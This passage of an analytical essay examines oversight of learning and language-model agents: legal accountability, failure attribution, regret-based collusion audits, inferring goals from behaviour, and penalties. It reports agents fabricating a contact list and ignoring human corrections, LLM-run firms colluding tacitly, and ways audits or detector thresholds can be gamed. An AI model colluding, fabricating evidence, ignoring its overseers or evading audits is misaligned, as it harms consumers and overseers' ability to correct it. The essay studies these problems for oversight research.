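Firms also have little guidance. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published none specifically on agents. The European standards for logging and human oversight were still drafts, planned for completion in the last quarter of the year. They conclude from the Act itself that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This would apply to a learning agent like the pump if its owner used it for a high-risk purpose and kept no earlier versions of its table.

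Assigning an owner is also legally complicated, because one firm may supply the language model, a second may build the agent and a third may use it, and the Act gives each of them different duties. A register with one name per agent would have to show which of these roles the named firm holds.

Singapore's media development authority, IMDA, issued guidance in 2026 called the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Reid and colleagues cite it in support of giving agents their own entries in an organisation's existing access system, so that they don't borrow a person's credentials. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an initiative on agent standards that also covers identity and authorisation. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Neither programme requires the three firms in the charging example to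 join their logs.

### Finding the responsible agent in a complete log

Even if the firms join their logs, somebody still has to read the result and work out what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models can do this. It introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains logs of failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents, some designed by hand and others by an algorithm. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error, and the models then tried to identify both.

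The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. An overseer that penalised agents based on the best method for identifying them would punish the wrong one almost half the time. No method was best at both tasks. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while reading it one step at a time worked better for finding the step.

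The causal graphs described earlier have since done better on this benchmark, though its labels are an imperfect standard because there are disputes over which step was decisive. The benchmark also covers only language-model agents, whose logs are mostly text. The pump's log is a column of numbers, so a short program can find every draw above 4 units.

People can't simply take over reading the logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need more than 190 hours to read them. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who face a stream of automated decisions come to trust them too readily, or approve them by reflex. They suggest limiting each reviewer's load and planting known errors to see how many the reviewer catches. They also suggest having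 reviewers reconstruct finished tasks and measuring their accuracy and speed. Such tests would directly measure whether a log is readable, which the benchmark scores of language models don't.

A log is easier to read if each entry gives the source of its claims. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 model referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four of them searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. A note on the file recording which agent had made it and from what evidence would have exposed the mistake.

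### Owners who can't understand or stop their agents

Even with a perfect record, the accountable owner may be someone who didn't know what the agent was doing and couldn't have stopped it. Naming that person gives the injured party somebody to complain to but does little to prevent the harm.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that nobody can supervise an agent action by action. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of the agent, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would notice some harms too late. They propose that she set the agent's rules and values in advance, specify when it must refer a matter to her, and later inspect what it did and revise the rules.

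On this account, she must answer for the agent's conduct even if she wasn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. Baum and colleagues also separate the ways the arrangement can fail, each of which gives the overseer a different place to look. In the van charger example, a failure of specification would mean that the delivery company never set a limit for shortages. A failure of translation would mean that the company set a limit, but it reached the agent in a form that meant something else. A failure of compliance would mean that the agent received the limit correctly but exceeded it, and a failure of inspection would mean that nobody checked the draws afterwards.

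This is a good reply where the owner could have set limits. It is weaker if the delivery company rents the van charger as a sealed service and the vendor replaces the model overnight. The company can then only choose the vendor and restrict what the agent can do. Because an owner should answer only for what it could have taken precautions against, it seems fairer for the vendor to answer for the new model's behaviour.

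The power to stop an agent is separate from the duty to answer for it, and an owner may have only one of them. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to pause an agent, revoke its access to tools and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect. This power is limited when agents belong to different firms. If the delivery company shuts down the van charger, the hardware firm's agent may keep carrying out the order. Stopping an agent can also cause damage, as it would if the owner of the cold store switched off its program on a hot day and left nothing to run the cooling.

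The delivery company would therefore need a contract that lets it cancel the order directly with the hardware firm, and a limiter on its supply line for the hours when nobody is watching.

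## Can a learning agent be judged without access to its algorithm or goals?

The van charger's vendor doesn't show the overseer the model or its training goals, so the overseer has only a record of what the charger did. If behavior is enough to judge an agent, one test on such records should work for every learning algorithm, and access to the code wouldn't change the verdicts. People who want to inspect agents' internals expect instead that two agents can have identical records and still need different treatment, and that more records of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

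The most detailed argument for judging a learning agent by its behaviour comes from research on pricing algorithms, and the argument against it comes from attempts to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour.

### Regret

Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned under some alternative, with everyone else's actions unchanged. If an agent earns 300 over 100 rounds, and the best single action repeated in every round would have earned 360, its average regret is $(360-300)/100 = 0.6$. This version is called external regret:

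$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u^t(a) - u^t(a^t)\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $a^t$ is the action the agent took in round $t$, and $u^t(a)$ is what the agent would have earned by taking action $a$ in that round.

Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, uses a more flexible alternative. A replacement rule $\sigma$ assigns a substitute to each action, and the agent's record is compared with the best such rule:

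$$R_{\text{cal}} = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u^t(\sigma(a^t)) - u^t(a^t)\right].$$

Suppose the agent that earned 300 could choose between actions A, B and C, and chose A in half the rounds and C in the other half.

| Rounds | Earned | If A | If B | If C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds in which it chose A | 100 | 100 | 180 | 120 |
| 50 rounds in which it chose C | 200 | 250 | 180 | 200 |
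| All 100 rounds | 300 | 350 | 360 | 320 |

The best fixed action is B, which gives the external regret of 0.6. But the agent would have earned $180 + 250 = 430$ by replacing every A with B and every C with A, so its calibrated regret is 1.3. Calibrated regret is never lower than external regret, because always playing one fixed action, such as B, is also a replacement rule.

An agent that varies its actions may be responding to something the overseer can't see, such as a forecast of a busy hour. Calibrated regret measures whether each action was the best one in the rounds where the agent chose it, so the overseer doesn't need to know what the agent was responding to.

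### An audit for collusion

Sellers that use learning algorithms can charge more than competitive prices without communicating. American courts generally require evidence of an express agreement to find collusion, partly because they can't observe sellers' intentions. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that needs neither evidence of an agreement nor the source code. Under this test, a seller is non-collusive if it responds about as well as it can to the market it faces, as measured by whether its calibrated regret shrinks towards zero over time.

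Inspecting a learning agent's code is expensive and may expose trade secrets, and the weights of a neural network explain little about its behaviour. Running the algorithm on test inputs is also unreliable, since a firm could design it to behave well only under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

For each round, the auditor needs the probability the seller gave to each price, the price it posted and the share of possible demand it served, but not the competitors' prices. These records don't show how much the seller would have sold at other prices, so the auditor estimates this by giving more weight to results at prices the seller was less likely to post. If the seller posts a price with probability 0.1 and serves 0.4 of demand, the auditor enters $0.4/0.1 = 4$ for that price in that round, and 0 in rounds when the seller posts a different price. Over many similar rounds, the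 entries average 0.4, which is the share of demand the seller serves at that price.

This works only if the seller sometimes tries each price. If its algorithm doesn't, the seller can post a random price with a small probability, which slightly reduces profit.

The auditor also doesn't know what the product costs the seller, so it calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest result. It then adds a margin of error and passes the seller if the total is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the target regret. Hartline and colleagues prove that the test is accurate with probability at least $1-\alpha$ once the number of rounds reaches

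$$T = 2\log\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}}+1\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar{p}$ is the highest of them and $\underline{\pi}$ is the lowest probability the seller gives to any price. "Accurate" here means passing a sufficiently exploratory seller whose true regret is at most $r$, and failing one whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost.

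The guarantee can require an enormous number of rounds. With five prices up to 1, a target regret of 0.05, a 1% minimum probability for each price and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.4 billion rounds, or roughly 45 years at one decision per second. That number is sufficient, but a better analysis might show that far fewer rounds are enough. For now, the guarantee suits only very busy online markets.

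### Why the audit uses calibrated regret

Many common learning algorithms keep external regret low, so a regulator might prefer to test for that. Hartline, Long and Zhang show why this test isn't enough with an example of two sellers whose competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The second always charges 0.66.

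No single price would earn the first seller more than this mixture, so its external regret isn't positive. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that checking sellers' external regret can fail to detect high prices even when no seller has private information. In its example, one seller uses a common type of algorithm that favours whichever price has earned most so far. The other seller exploits this to get it to charge above the competitive level in a substantial fraction of the rounds. Both earn more than they could in competition, and each seller's external regret tends to zero.

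A seller can also lead a competitor with low calibrated regret to charge high prices, but the seller that does this then has high calibrated regret. The two can't both have vanishing calibrated regret while they keep prices above the competitive level. The audit therefore protects buyers only if it covers every seller that could lead another to charge high prices.

### The refined test and its simulation

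The 2025 paper also removes the requirement that sellers try every price. Since demand can't rise when a price rises, the auditor assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller might have posted in that round. If there is no such price, it assumes full demand. This gives the highest regret compatible with the data, which Hartline and colleagues call pessimistic regret. The seller has to show that this figure is low.

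An algorithm can now avoid a few prices and still pass, but one that never experiments is still at a disadvantage. Suppose a fixed-rule program always charges 0.50 and serves 40% of demand, in a market where prices can go up to 0.95. The auditor must assume that 0.95 would also have served 40%. This gives a pessimistic regret of at least $0.45 \times 0.4 = 0.18$ per round, whatever the product costs, even if 0.50 was the best possible price.

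Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers to see how much unknown costs matter. The sellers used a version of Q-learning, the pump's learning method, that keeps one estimate per price. They had costs of 0.1 and 0.2, chose among 19 prices and competed for a million rounds. Over 100 repetitions, they usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium.

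The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who considered 0.3 plausible would clear it. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend investigating which costs are reasonable, and suggest that outside suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter.

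These verdicts compare the estimate directly with the threshold, without the test's margin of error. The sellers experimented in 1% of rounds, so each of the 19 prices had a minimum probability of about 0.0005. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, far above the market's maximum price of 0.95. Both sellers would therefore have failed the full test however they behaved. The simulation shows how an assumed cost can hide high prices, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply to it.

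### One test for many algorithms

The same audit works for a table, a neural network or a language model because its formulas use only probabilities, actions and results. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) argues that this is an advantage for regulation because firms can keep their code secret and develop new methods as long as their swap regret vanishes. The definition also applies to each seller separately, so a seller can comply whatever its competitors do.

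Some agents can supply the data more easily than others. When a Q-learning agent experiments at a fixed rate, the probability that it chooses each price is known, but a language-model agent may post a price without reporting how likely it was to choose another. Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can instead use how often each price appears over a period if the probabilities change slowly enough, though they leave open how to verify this condition. Their simulation contained only Q-learning sellers, so the claim that the test works across algorithms is based on the test's design and hasn't been checked in a mixed population.

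The audit also depends on knowing much of the seller's goal. The seller's profit is the price minus the cost, multiplied by sales, and only the cost is unknown. The overseer of the power site has no such formula for the van charger, whose goal might be early departures, cheap electricity or a reserve for the next day.

Low regret also means something different on the power site. In a market, regulators want each seller to pursue its own profit independently, because this keeps prices down. When agents share a supply, the same behaviour can cause a shortage. Suppose that in 20 of 100 steps there is a shortage and the van charger limits itself to 4 units, though a fifth would have been worth 1 to it each time. If it chose well otherwise, its calibrated regret is 0.2. If it had taken the fifth unit every time, it would have broken the norm but had no regret.

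### What the audit lets through

Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that two kinds of seller can pass while charging too much. One acts as if its costs were higher than they are, and the other ignores information that would have led it to lower its prices. They argue that regulators already face both problems with human sellers.

A seller could also flip a coin before the first round and run a collusive algorithm on heads and a competitive one on tails. If the coin lands on tails, the seller passes the audit, even if the auditor has other evidence about the coin. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no estimator can reliably recover the whole algorithm's regret from the record of one run, however long, because the record contains only one of the two branches. The audit therefore judges what an agent did in one run and can't certify its algorithm.

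Tests that examine one agent at a time can also miss coordination between agents. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes bidders who collude while each bidder's bids, taken separately, have the same distribution as in a competitive market. A test that compares one bidder's prices with a competitive benchmark will detect the collusion no more often than it wrongly flags an honest bidder. The paper extends this argument to regret audits, where an auditor who tolerates the ordinary noise in honest bids will also pass the colluding bidders. The extension holds only if the variation in bids really is noise, which the paper's measurements make plausible but don't prove.

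A seller that hasn't colluded can also fail the test, because pricing badly through incompetence produces high regret. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

### Many goals fit the same conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) showed that even when the agent acts optimally and the observer knows its entire policy, many different rewards may explain that policy. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this method still assumes that the agent acted optimally.

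Without that assumption the problem is worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy:

$$\pi = p(R).$$

The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward. An observer who sees only $\pi$ can therefore attribute any goal to the agent by changing their assumptions about its competence.

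Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | Zero for everything |
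| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |

Any correct explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, since applying the planner to the reward must give $\pi$. Each absurd explanation contains that information and only a few lines more, so a sensible explanation can't be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it will usually be longer, because it also has to describe the agent's particular biases. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the explanation's length. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that wants full vans from one that wants empty vans and always chooses the worst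 way to get them.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the argument requires a language that can express basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its formal argument does not assume that the agent is human.

Suppose the van charger can draw up to 5 units, and the pump and cold store together request 6. A greedy van charger values each unit at 1, ignores the others and plans well, so it takes 5. A cooperative one also values each unit at 1 but subtracts 3 if it causes a shortage. With a correct forecast it would take 4 units, worth 4, because taking 5 would be worth only $5-3=2$. But it plans badly and always assumes the others will request 5 in total, so it believes 5 units are available and also takes 5.

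Both versions take 5 units in every situation that arises at the site, so no one can tell them apart using ordinary logs, however many there are. The simulated seller posed the same problem on a small scale, since its prices were consistent with both a seller that had a cost of 0.1 and charged too much and a seller that had a cost of 0.3 and competed.

Stronger assumptions can make goals recoverable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that choose partly at random, in a known way that makes better actions more likely. They show that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments or with two different weights on future reward. The observer has to know how the agent plans. An engineer can find this in the pump's learning program, but the van charger's vendor doesn't provide it.

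People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they act, and that people didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. An overseer may apply the same assumptions to a language model that talks like a person, but the record of the model's draws can't confirm that they apply.

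### Judging compliance without knowing goals

An overseer doesn't need to know an agent's goals to identify a breach, because rules about public events determine what counts as one. When demand was 11, the van charger took 5 units and broke the 4-unit norm, whether it was the greedy version or the cooperative one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't affect that verdict, because the norm refers to neither reward nor planning.

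The reply is weaker when the overseer wants to know whether the van charger will do it again. If neither the agent nor its circumstances change, the record is a good guide, and both versions will take 5 units in the next shortage. But the overseer usually intends to change something. Suppose the site controller starts announcing the other agents' requests before each draw, and both versions take account of the announcement. The cooperative version sees that the others want 6 units and reduces its draw to 4, while the greedy version still takes 5. The remedy works only if the charger is cooperative, and the overseer could not have told from the old record which version it had.

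The coin-flipping seller shows that prediction can fail even when goals are not in question, because a run without violations on one branch is weak evidence of what the program will do after a restart.

The reply gives no way to tell whether the breach was intended. The greedy version knew it would cause a shortage and the cooperative version didn't, but their logs are identical. An overseer can avoid the issue by adopting rules that don't depend on intent, as Hartline and colleagues do for collusion. But if a rule treats a deliberate breach as worse than a mistaken one, the overseer needs evidence from outside the log, such as the agent's internals or the vendor's training records.

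Being able to query a policy would make its behavior easier to predict. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, consider an auditor who can't read the sellers' code but can query frozen copies of their pricing policies. From the responses, the auditor builds a graph of how the policies move the market from one situation to the next. The graph can reveal schemes in which sellers punish a price cut and then return to high prices, even if nobody cut prices during the period on record.

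Two features of the graph were strongly correlated with a standard measure of collusive profit. One was the highest betweenness of any situation, meaning how often paths between other situations pass through it. The other was the number of situations that lead directly to the one where prices settle. These results come from a preliminary draft and cover only Q-learning. Because the policy is frozen, the graph describes what the agent would do now and may not hold after further training.

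An experiment could directly compare how much different kinds of access help overseers predict an agent's behavior. Researchers would train pairs of agents with known rewards and planning limits, matching each pair so that both agents behave identically in ordinary shortages. The pairs should include Q-tables, neural networks and language-model agents. One group of overseers would receive only the logs, a second could also query frozen copies of the agents, and a third could also inspect their internals. Half of each group would be told which learning algorithm the agents used. All the overseers would then predict each agent's draws after the controller began announcing requests, after electricity prices changed and after the agents learned that nobody was checking the meter.

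The members of a matched pair can't be told apart from logs alone, so the first group should do no better than chance. We would learn more from how much better the other groups do, and from whether that improvement is as large for language models as for tables.

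## Do the same penalties correct every kind of agent?

An overseer that has found a violation usually wants to prevent the next one. A penalty changes conduct only if the agent, or somebody who controls it, responds, so imposing the same penalty on all agents for the same conduct may not correct every one of them.

Suppose a fifth unit of power is worth 1 to each agent on the power site, and the site deducts 1.25 from the reward of any agent that takes that unit during a shortage. At first the pump's table rates 5 units 1 point higher than 4. Each time the pump takes 5 and is penalised, its estimate for 5 moves a tenth of the way towards a new value, which is 0.25 below the estimate for 4. If nothing else changes, the pump prefers 4 units after 16 penalised draws. But if it can't observe shortages, its table averages over steps with and without a penalty. If half of those steps have a shortage,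 the average penalty is 0.625, so the pump keeps taking 5.

The cold store's program has no reward to deduct from, so it will keep requesting 5 units on hot days until its maintainer edits the code. A deduction also has no effect on the van charger's language model while the model is running. Somebody has to write the penalty into the text the model reads or restrict its permissions, or the vendor, who alone can train the model, has to use the record in later training. The model also has to interpret a penalty written as text. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), for example, a purchasing agent facing the largest fine is told that a $7,200 fine is "likely" but is given no probability.

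### Three tiers of intervention

Alqithami's framework has three ways to intervene after an alarm, and they need different kinds of access.

The default correction is a reward penalty. The framework adds up each agent's responsibility scores over the last 25 steps, selects the agents with the highest totals and reduces each one's rewards for the next 25 steps in proportion to its total. An agent that has triggered two penalties within 100 seconds gets a policy patch, a small neural network that clamps the agent's action scores to block actions the norm forbids. If the framework flags possible collusion, it can also throttle the communication links between agents with high responsibility scores.

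| Intervention | Access it needs | Pump | Cold store | Van charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | The reward the agent learns from | Works gradually | No effect | No effect at run time unless the model is told |
| Policy patch | The step between the agent's scores and its action | Can block table entries above 4 units | Has no scores, so someone must add a cap to the code | Needs a check on the tool call that requests power |
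| Link throttling | The network | Limits messages, not power | Limits messages, not power | Limits messages, not power |

The van charger needs a different kind of patch because a language model's scores apply to pieces of text. The model can word the same request for 5 units in many ways, so it is easier to check the number in the finished tool call. That check could run outside the model as a hard constraint, without the vendor's help.

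Throttling multiplies the weight of the link between agents $i$ and $j$ by $1 - \tilde\rho_i \tilde\rho_j$, where $\tilde\rho$ is an agent's total score. These totals can exceed 1 because they cover many events. Two agents with totals of 2 and 1 would get a multiplier of $-1$, which makes no sense for a communication link, so an implementation would need to set any negative multiplier to zero.

If three separate alerts occur within 300 seconds, the framework freezes learning rates and calls in a human operator. Freezing the pump's table stops its behavior from getting worse, but also stops it from learning from the penalties. The freeze has no effect on the cold store, which doesn't learn.

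### Penalties and patches in the simulations

Alqithami tested the components separately in the resource-sharing game, with no Byzantine agents and 30 runs per method. The following figures are for 10 agents. A violation counts as executed only if it takes effect, so an attempt that a clamp blocks doesn't count.

| Method | Executed violation ratio |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.520 |
| PPO with the framework's reward penalties | 0.520 |
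| PPO with policy patches | 0.411 |
| Full framework | 0.411 |
| Hard constraint on every agent | 0 |

The framework's reward penalties made no measurable difference, and all of the improvement came from the patches. The results with 50 and 100 agents follow the same pattern. The experiment contradicts Alqithami's claim that "local penalties suffice for global goals" and the paper's conclusion that reward penalties proportional to responsibility are enough to limit violations.

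The label "plain PPO" is also slightly misleading, because the ordinary reward in both games already includes a penalty for each violation, set at 0.2 in this test, and every learner receives it. The agents violated the norm about half the time despite this penalty, perhaps because the extra units were worth more than 0.2. So the comparison measures the effect of adding a second penalty.

The second penalty may have failed because of its timing. Once the framework has selected an agent, it deducts the same amount in each of the next 25 steps whether or not the agent complies, so the agent has no immediate reason to comply. It could avoid the penalty only by learning which of its earlier actions led to the alarm. A method that tied its extra penalty directly to violations did slightly better in the public-goods game, where it lowered the ratio from 0.311 to 0.294 with 50 agents. The full framework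 reached 0.268.

Patches prevented only some of the violations, because the framework applies them after repeated alarms and only to selected agents. When Alqithami removed attribution, the ratio returned to 0.520, so the benefit depends on patching the right agents. The reported figures don't show whether patched agents stopped trying to take too much or kept trying while the patch blocked them.

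The full framework lowered executed violations relative to plain PPO in 96% of the 324 regimes, by a median of 11.9%. The gain shrinks as the population grows. In the resource-sharing game without Byzantine agents, the reduction was about 21% with 10 agents, about 17% with 50, about 10% with 100, 6.2% with 200 and 1.5% with 500. When 5% of agents were Byzantine, it was 9.3% with 200 agents and 4.1% with 500. Alqithami describes the advantage as persisting at scale, which is true only in that it stays above zero. If the framework targets a fixed number of agents after each alarm, a larger population would dilute the effect, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

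### The bounded-compromise theorem

Alqithami supports the case for penalties with a theorem about the long-run share of steps in which some agent breaks the norm. Let $\alpha$ be the alarm rate, $H$ the number of steps a penalty lasts, $\lambda$ the penalty per step and $g$ the most an adversary can gain. If $\lambda H$ exceeds $g$, the theorem states that the share of violations is at most

$$\eta^* = \frac{\alpha H}{\lambda H - g}.$$

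With an alarm rate of 0.05, a window of 25 steps and a penalty of 0.2 per step, the numerator is 1.25 and the total penalty is 5. If the adversary can gain 2, the bound is $1.25/3$, or 0.42. If it can gain 4, the bound is 1.25, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. Both cases satisfy the theorem's condition. With these settings, the formula gives a bound below 1 only for gains below 3.75, although according to the abstract the share is strictly below 1 whenever the expected cost of intervention exceeds the adversary's expected payoff.

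The proof has a more serious problem with units. Its assumptions define $g$ as the adversary's gain per step, so the adversary can gain $25g$ over a window of $H = 25$ steps. The summary of the proof compares $gH$ with $\lambda H$ and describes the difference as negative "by construction". The difference is negative only if the penalty per step exceeds the gain per step, $\lambda > g$, but the theorem requires only that the penalty for the whole window exceed the gain from a single step, $\lambda H > g$. In the first case above, an adversary that gains 2 per step gains 50 over the window and is penalized only 5. The detailed proof starts from the same 25-step gain but drops the factor of $H$ in the next line.

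Putting the factor back would change the bound to $\alpha/(\lambda - g)$. A penalty of 0.2 would then give a bound below 1 only for gains under 0.15 per step, instead of under 3.75. The framework also multiplies the penalty by the agent's responsibility score, but the proof leaves this step out. An agent with a score of 0.44 for the event that set off the alarm would be penalized 0.088 per step under the theorem's rule, not 0.2.

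Even the repaired formula doesn't hold for every agent. A fixed-rule program that breaks the norm at every step never changes its policy, so it meets the theorem's assumption that agents change their policies less and less over time. Yet whatever penalty the overseer imposes, the share of violations will still be 1. The theorem allows Byzantine agents to behave in any way, so it should cover this program, but the proof draws conclusions about the agent's conduct from its losses without assuming that losses affect what it does. The idea behind the theorem is reasonable for agents that respond to reward and lose more from each violation than they gain, but it gives no guarantee for the cold store.

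### Incentives for agents that learn

Stronger results exist for agents known to learn well from reward. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a repeated game between a learner whose average external regret shrinks towards zero and an opponent called the optimizer. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other player choose its best response. An overseer that announces a schedule of penalties makes this kind of commitment.

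An optimizer can provably earn close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The optimizer adjusts its strategy slightly so that the action it wants the learner to take is better for the learner than every alternative by a clear margin. The learner loses at least that margin each time it chooses another action, and its regret guarantee limits how often this can happen.

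On the power site, taking the fifth unit earns an agent 1 and costs it 1.25, so it loses 0.25 each time. Suppose its total regret over $T$ shortages is at most $\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 shortages its regret is at most 100, so it has taken the fifth unit at most 400 times, or in 4% of shortages. After a million shortages the limit is 0.4%. The overseer needs to know what the fifth unit is worth to the agent but not how the agent learns. This is the best argument for uniform penalties, but it applies only to agents with such a bound on their regret. The cold store's program has no such bound, nobody has established one for the van charger's model, and a pump that experiments at a fixed rate will keep accumulating regret.

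The guarantee also doesn't ensure that different learners respond equally fast. Many common algorithms are mean-based, so they favour whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. Suppose a mean-based agent has been through 1,000 shortages without penalties. Taking 5 units has built up a lead of 1,000 points over taking 4, and the new penalty reduces that lead by 0.25 per shortage. The agent will prefer 4 units only after about 4,000 more shortages, whereas the pump, which gradually forgets old rewards, needed 16 penalised draws. An overseer that judged the penalty after a few hundred shortages would conclude that it works on the pump and fails on the other agent.

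Slow forgetting can also be exploited. Deng and colleagues construct a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the optimizer earns an average of 1 per round from a mean-based learner by changing strategy halfway through. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, find a similar result for payments. Their example has an employer, who gains 1 from each success, and an agent with three levels of effort:

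| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

With a constant payment for success, the employer earns at most 1/3 per round. It does better by paying slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards. The agent works at full effort while paid. When payment stops, half effort has as good a record as full effort, and from then on the agent loses only 1/6 per round at half effort, compared with 1/2 at full effort. The agent therefore works at half effort without pay until the end. The employer's average rises to 5/12 per round, and the agent ends with roughly nothing.

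An agent with vanishing swap regret, the measure used earlier to audit sellers for collusion, can't be exploited this way. Guruganesh and colleagues note that no changing contract beats the best constant one against such an agent. They also show that the employer's advantage over mean-based agents shrinks sharply if the employer doesn't know when the relationship will end. Since oversight normally has no fixed end, a constant, published penalty loses little compared with a changing one, and it doesn't depend on which kind of learner the overseer faces.

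The time it takes to find the right penalty can still vary greatly with the kind of learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which an optimizer that starts without knowing the best strategy can find it in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions if the learner has vanishing swap regret, but needs exponentially many rounds if the learner is mean-based. The optimizer's guarantee also weakens when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer earns less than the Stackelberg value, though a weaker guarantee holds, based on the learners coordinating their responses.

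### Sanctions on language-model agents

Language-model agents may respond to a sanction because they read about it, without any change to their weights. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests this most directly. In its experiment, two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. The price of each product fell as its total output rose, as in the Cournot model of competition. Each firm could raise its profit by specialising in one product and leaving the other to its competitor, a form of collusion that needs no messages.

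The firms played under three regimes. In the first, nothing restrained them. In the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, a governance graph listed the states a firm could be in, from active to warned, fined and suspended, and the permitted moves between them, including ways back to good standing. Fixed code checked the public market data for signs of collusion and applied the sanctions. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm's production was forced to zero. In every round, both firms' prompts included a notice with their status, the conduct being monitored and advice on how to recover.

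The outcome was a collusion score from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. Each regime had 90 runs.

| Regime | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 Mini | Grok-4 Fast | All runs, including mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2.80 | 2.93 | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 2.73 | 3.60 | 2.40 | 3.02 |
| Sanctions | 1.93 | 2.07 | 1.53 | 1.82 |

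The written ban helped with Grok-4 Fast and seems to have made GPT-5 Mini worse. Sanctions lowered the score for all three models and all three mixed pairs. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the ban and 6% with sanctions. This is good evidence that one set of sanctions can work on language models from different vendors. It is weaker evidence that the fines caused the improvement, because the notices also listed the signs the code checked for and explained how to recover. Testing the same notices without deductions would separate the two effects. The detector and the outcome score also used closely related measures, so firms may have learned to avoid those signs while colluding in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

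They explain the result with a condition for deterrence,

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a sanction, $S$ the expected loss from it and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit from colluding. Suppose a firm earns 100 per round by competing and 150 by colluding. Counting only the fine, the lowest rate takes 52.5, so the firm has to expect it in at least 95% of rounds. The highest rate takes 150, and a probability of one third is enough. As printed, the condition has the same weakness as Alqithami's theorem, because it compares the extra profit from one round with a sanction that may come only once in a monitoring window. If the window lasts five rounds, the sanction has to outweigh five rounds of extra profit.

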